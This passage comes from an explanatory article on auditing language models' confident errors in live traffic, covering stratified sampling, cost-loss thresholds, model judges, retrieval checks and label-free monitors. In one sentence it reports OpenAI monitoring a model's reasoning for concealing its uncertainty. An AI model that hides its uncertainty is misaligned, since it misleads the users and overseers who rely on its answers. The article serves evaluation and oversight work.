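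The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated for this to work. Choi and colleagues use them only to sort the answers into groups, and the random draw within each group keeps the estimate unbiased. They tested this on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% correctly. They simulated thousands of audits in which the auditor saw only some of the grades, and the estimates averaged very close to the true figure. These benchmark questions came with an answer key, but an auditor of live traffic would also have to find the right answers.

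The reviewers should use sources that are independent of the model, such as a civil register or a drug label, and they shouldn't see the model's confidence. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used AI to classify 19,405 publications and similarly had a reviewer check 1,000 of them without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. The study then multiplied one of its main AI-generated counts by 0.415 to correct for the errors this audit revealed.

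Reviewers won't be able to verify every answer. Suppose they check 500 rare answers and find 350 right, 100 wrong and 50 that they can't verify. The error rate in the sample is then between 20% and 30%. Leaving out the 50 gives 22%, but that assumes the model is right as often on facts that are hard to verify as on the others.

To get from the samples to an error rate for real traffic, the auditor weights each stratum by its size:

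overall error rate = Σ (stratum's share of traffic × error rate in its sample)

The Brier score terms need the same weights. Suppose 60% of a model's rare answers have a confidence of 0.97 and the other 40% have 0.50. An auditor checks 400 of the confident answers, of which 75% are right, and 100 of the others, of which 40% are right. Weighted by traffic share, accuracy is 61%, reliability error is 0.033 and resolution is 0.029. Pooling the 500 checks without weights would give 68%, 0.041 and 0.020. If the next audit split its checks differently, the unweighted numbers would change even if the model hadn't.

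Weighted properly, the terms show whether an update calls for a new recalibration table or for a better confidence measure.

### How many answers to check

In the example with 100,000 confident answers, 1% of the traffic is rare with a 25% error rate, and the rest has a 1% error rate. The overall error rate is

0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0124,

or 1.24%. A developer who saw only this figure would have little reason to suspect that a quarter of the confident answers about rare subjects were wrong.

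A simple random sample wouldn't reveal much about them either. Here are two ways to use 1,000 checks:

| Sample | Rare answers checked | Standard error, rare error rate | Standard error, overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drawn from all confident answers | About 10 | 0.137 | 0.0035 |
| 500 rare and 500 others | 500 | 0.019 | 0.0044 |

With about 10 rare answers, the auditor could easily find no errors or five. With 500, the estimated error rate for rare answers will usually fall between 21% and 29%. The equal split makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, which is acceptable here. It also makes the weights essential, because on average 130 of the 1,000 checked answers will be wrong, and that unweighted 13% is more than ten times the true overall rate.

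An auditor who wants to know about a small group of answers has to sample it far more heavily than its size would suggest. Choi and colleagues, who grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence, recommend checking groups in proportion to their size, but they were estimating overall accuracy, and most of the answers were in a few large groups. With 200 checks, their estimates had a typical error of 2.46 percentage points under proportional sampling, compared with 4.56 when the checks were split equally between groups.

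A smaller sample is enough to detect whether a stratum has a problem. If 2% of its answers are wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is 0.98ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% at *n* = 149, so 149 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The calculation assumes the answers are independent, so the sample shouldn't contain many answers about the same subject.

Tracking changes in the error rate takes more work. Suppose the rate on rare subjects rises from 25% to 30%. Two audits with 500 rare answers each would often miss the change, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,250 in each. Frequent comparisons also produce false alarms. An auditor who compares ten strata every month makes 120 comparisons a year, and at the usual 5% significance level, about six would look like real changes even if no error rate had changed.

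*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to statistical methods that limit such false alarms. It also recommends testing whether a drop in performance exceeds a threshold set in advance. The paper covers models that make medical predictions, not language models, but the same tests work on any set of graded answers.

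### When a check is worth its cost

An audit measures error rates, but someone still has to decide which answers to check before people act on them. Weather forecasting uses the cost-loss rule for decisions like this. Suppose gritting a road costs *C*, and ice on an ungritted road causes a loss of *L*. If the probability of ice is *p*, leaving the road ungritted has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so gritting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

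Checking a language model's answer is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/*L*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *C* is the cost of checking it and *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. An answer with 95% confidence is exactly at the threshold, so a company that trusted that figure would see no benefit in checking. If such answers are right only 75% of the time, the expected loss from not checking is 0.25 × 20 = 5, five times the cost of a check.

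The company should therefore use the error rate that the audit found for each stratum in place of the model's stated confidence. For the 100,000 confident answers, the costs would be:

| Policy | Cost of checks | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 24,800 | 24,800 |
| Check everything | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Check only rare subjects | 1,000 | 19,800 | 20,800 |

Checking only the rare answers takes the least work. It would take even less if a probe or another signal could pick out the riskier answers within each stratum.

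These totals assume that a check always finds the error. If checks find only half of the errors, each check prevents half as much loss and the threshold doubles to 10%.

The threshold also depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrong answer costs 200 instead of 20, the threshold drops to 0.5%, and even the familiar questions, with their 1% error rate, are worth checking. Showing that a stratum can safely go unchecked then takes a larger audit, because an auditor would need 598 checks without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%.

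### Seeded questions

Human checks are slow, so developers will want automatic tests between audits. They could add questions with known answers to the live traffic, where these questions pass through the same prompts, search tools and filters as users' questions. An automatic grader can mark the replies immediately, which would catch a drop in accuracy or a jump in confident errors soon after an update. Developers can also include as many rare questions as they like.

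Seeded questions stop working if they leak into the training data, because the model may then learn those answers without improving on other obscure facts. If the answer key repeats a Wikipedia error that the model also learned, the grader will mark the wrong answer as right. Developers may also write clearer questions than users do, so the error rate on seeded questions shouldn't replace the one from sampled traffic.

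For language models, the closest evidence comes from Wu, who planted faults instead of questions. Wu's rule was to break something deliberately after adding each automated check, to see whether the check would detect it. One new check did not, and the investigation found that 67 existing checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Auditors could test reviewers the same way, by slipping known wrong answers into the review set.

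### Disagreement with a second model

A developer can also put the same question to a second model and flag the answer if the two disagree. This catches errors that only one of the models makes, but it misses the errors they share, which are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on a large set of benchmarks and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their errors matched.

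Adding more models to an audit may not help, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

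Different models' errors may overlap less on obscure facts. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so even random guesses often match, but two models that each invent a birthplace can choose from thousands of towns. Auditors can measure the overlap themselves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times. For each pair of models, it compares every answer from one with every answer from the other. Among the answer pairs with at least one wrong answer, it counts how often both are wrong in the same way.

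False alarms could be an even bigger problem on rare questions. Suppose the first model gives 1,000 confident answers about rare subjects and 250 are wrong. The second model gives the same wrong answer on 120 of those 250 questions, so disagreement flags the other 130 errors. But the second model is also unreliable on these subjects, and it disagrees with 390 of the first model's 750 right answers. Only 130 of the 520 flagged answers are therefore errors, or 25%, the same rate reviewers would expect from picking answers at random.

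The second model can instead act as a judge that accepts or rejects the first model's answer. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for the judge's mistakes. If it accepts a share *s* of right answers, a share *f* of wrong ones and a share *q* of all answers, then

accuracy = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

People still have to grade some answers to estimate *s* and *f*, and those rates may not carry over from familiar questions to rare ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones on familiar questions, but 95% and 80% on rare ones. If 75% of the answers to rare questions are right, the judge accepts 91.25% of all answers to those questions. With the rates from familiar questions, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 102.5%. A smaller shift could produce a wrong estimate that still looks plausible.

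Using a model as a judge also rarely reduced the number of human grades needed. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge with another model on text questions. Even under ideal conditions, only six pairings needed fewer human grades than having people grade a simple random sample, and on questions with images none did. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, 84% of its verdicts were right, but correcting for its mistakes would have taken four times as many human grades as not using a judge.

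Developers can also ask the same model a question several times and check whether its answers agree. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each trivia question from the Apple model, and disagreement among them separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.749. Having the model decline to answer whenever its samples disagreed reduced confident made-up answers to questions with false premises from 75% to 3%. The method will still miss an error that the model repeats in every sample. Huang and colleagues, however, reported a near-chance result for post-trained models, so developers should test the method on rare questions with their own model.

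### Retrieval checks

A retrieval check looks for documents about the subject and compares the answer with them. Unlike asking another model to answer from memory, it can catch an error that every model shares, as long as a good source contradicts the error. For a footballer's birthplace, one reliable club page would be enough.

Checking a model's answer against retrieved pages fails when no relevant page exists, or when the search finds a different person with the same name. The check can also approve a false answer if the pages repeat a mistake the model learned in training. This may be a growing problem for obscure subjects, where the only available page could be one written with AI. A model usually compares the answer with the source, and it can misread the source.

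Developers already use checks of this kind, but evidence of how well they work on rare subjects is hard to find. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, OpenAI used a model with web access to grade GPT-5.2's answers and found major errors in 5.8% of responses. To judge that figure, readers would need to know how often the grader was wrong and how often it found no source. An audit can measure both by having people check a sample of the answers the grader approved.

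### Monitors that don't need graded answers

Label-free monitors try to detect a drop in accuracy without knowing any right answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, introduced one called D3M for classifiers, which are models that choose from a fixed list of labels. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The classifier learns a range of plausible final layers instead of just one.
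2. **Calibrate.** On familiar data, the monitor draws many versions of the final layer and counts how often each disagrees with the classifier's main prediction. It records the highest disagreement rate, then repeats this on many batches to learn what is normal.
3. **Deploy.** The monitor calculates the same rate on a batch of new, ungraded inputs. It raises an alarm if the rate is above, say, 95% of the values it recorded on familiar data.

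If nothing about the inputs has changed, this should give a false alarm for about 5% of batches. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart-disease records, small photographs, tissue slides and hospital data, but not on language models.

D3M is designed to detect a change in the inputs that makes the classifier less accurate. It could miss confident errors for three reasons. If the model was already wrong about rare subjects when the monitor was calibrated, those errors are part of its baseline. If only 1% of the questions in a batch are about rare subjects, disagreement on them barely changes the total. The sampled versions also share their earlier layers, so they may all give the same wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the versions mostly agree with the main prediction, and they add randomness to the sampling to compensate.

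A language model after confidence collapse would probably be a hard case for this method, because the method depends on disagreement and the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer. Until someone tests the method on such a model, developers should expect the monitor, at most, to prompt them to run the next audit early.

### Who could require audits and what they should publish

The developer pays for the checks while users bear most of the losses, so a developer acting in its own interest may check less than the cost-loss rule recommends. Companies that build products on a model could ask for an audit in their contracts, and regulators could require one in fields they already supervise.

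Official guidance may not be enough to ensure monitoring. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) emphasises monitoring medical software after release, but Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

A rule would also need a limit that an audit can test. Bajaj proposes failure budgets that range from one failure per 1,000 requests for uses such as medical triage to 100 per 1,000 for experiments, with severe failures counting more. To show with 95% confidence that a single stratum meets the strictest limit, with fewer than one wrong answer per 1,000, an audit would need 2,995 checks without an error.

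Auditors need access to the traffic and the confidence scores, which usually means working with the developer or the company that runs the product. They should test the version that people use. Pandey and colleagues point out that the Apple model available to developers differs from the specialised versions in Apple's own published tests.

Developers can measure errors on real traffic and publish the results, as OpenAI has done. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking had at least one major false claim, compared with 20.6% for the older GPT-4o. These are averages over all kinds of questions, with no separate figures for rare ones.

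Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it continue real conversations that users had started with GPT-5.5, and used a monitoring model to check its reasoning for misbehaviour. OpenAI predicted a 10% drop in cases where GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its uncertainty. Checking for concealed uncertainty could give early warning of some confident errors, but not of those where the model has no doubt about its false answer.

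A useful audit report would give, for each stratum:

- the number of answers in the traffic, the number checked and the number that reviewers couldn't settle
- the confidence measure and the threshold for a confident answer
- the error rate among confident answers and the three Brier score terms, with intervals
- the sources that reviewers used, and the error rate of any automatic grader
- the model version and settings, and any change since the last report

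Even the sample size isn't always public. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items. The 95% interval around 4.2% would be about 2.4% to 6% with 500 items, and 3.8% to 4.6% with 10,000.

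Reports are also hard to compare without details of their methods. OpenAI's chart shows that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were false and 4.8% of its responses contained major errors. In the later comparison that Aigazine describes, the same model's figures were 1.1% and 7.3%. Since the first rate fell by three quarters while the second rose by half, the tests must have differed in their questions, settings or grading.
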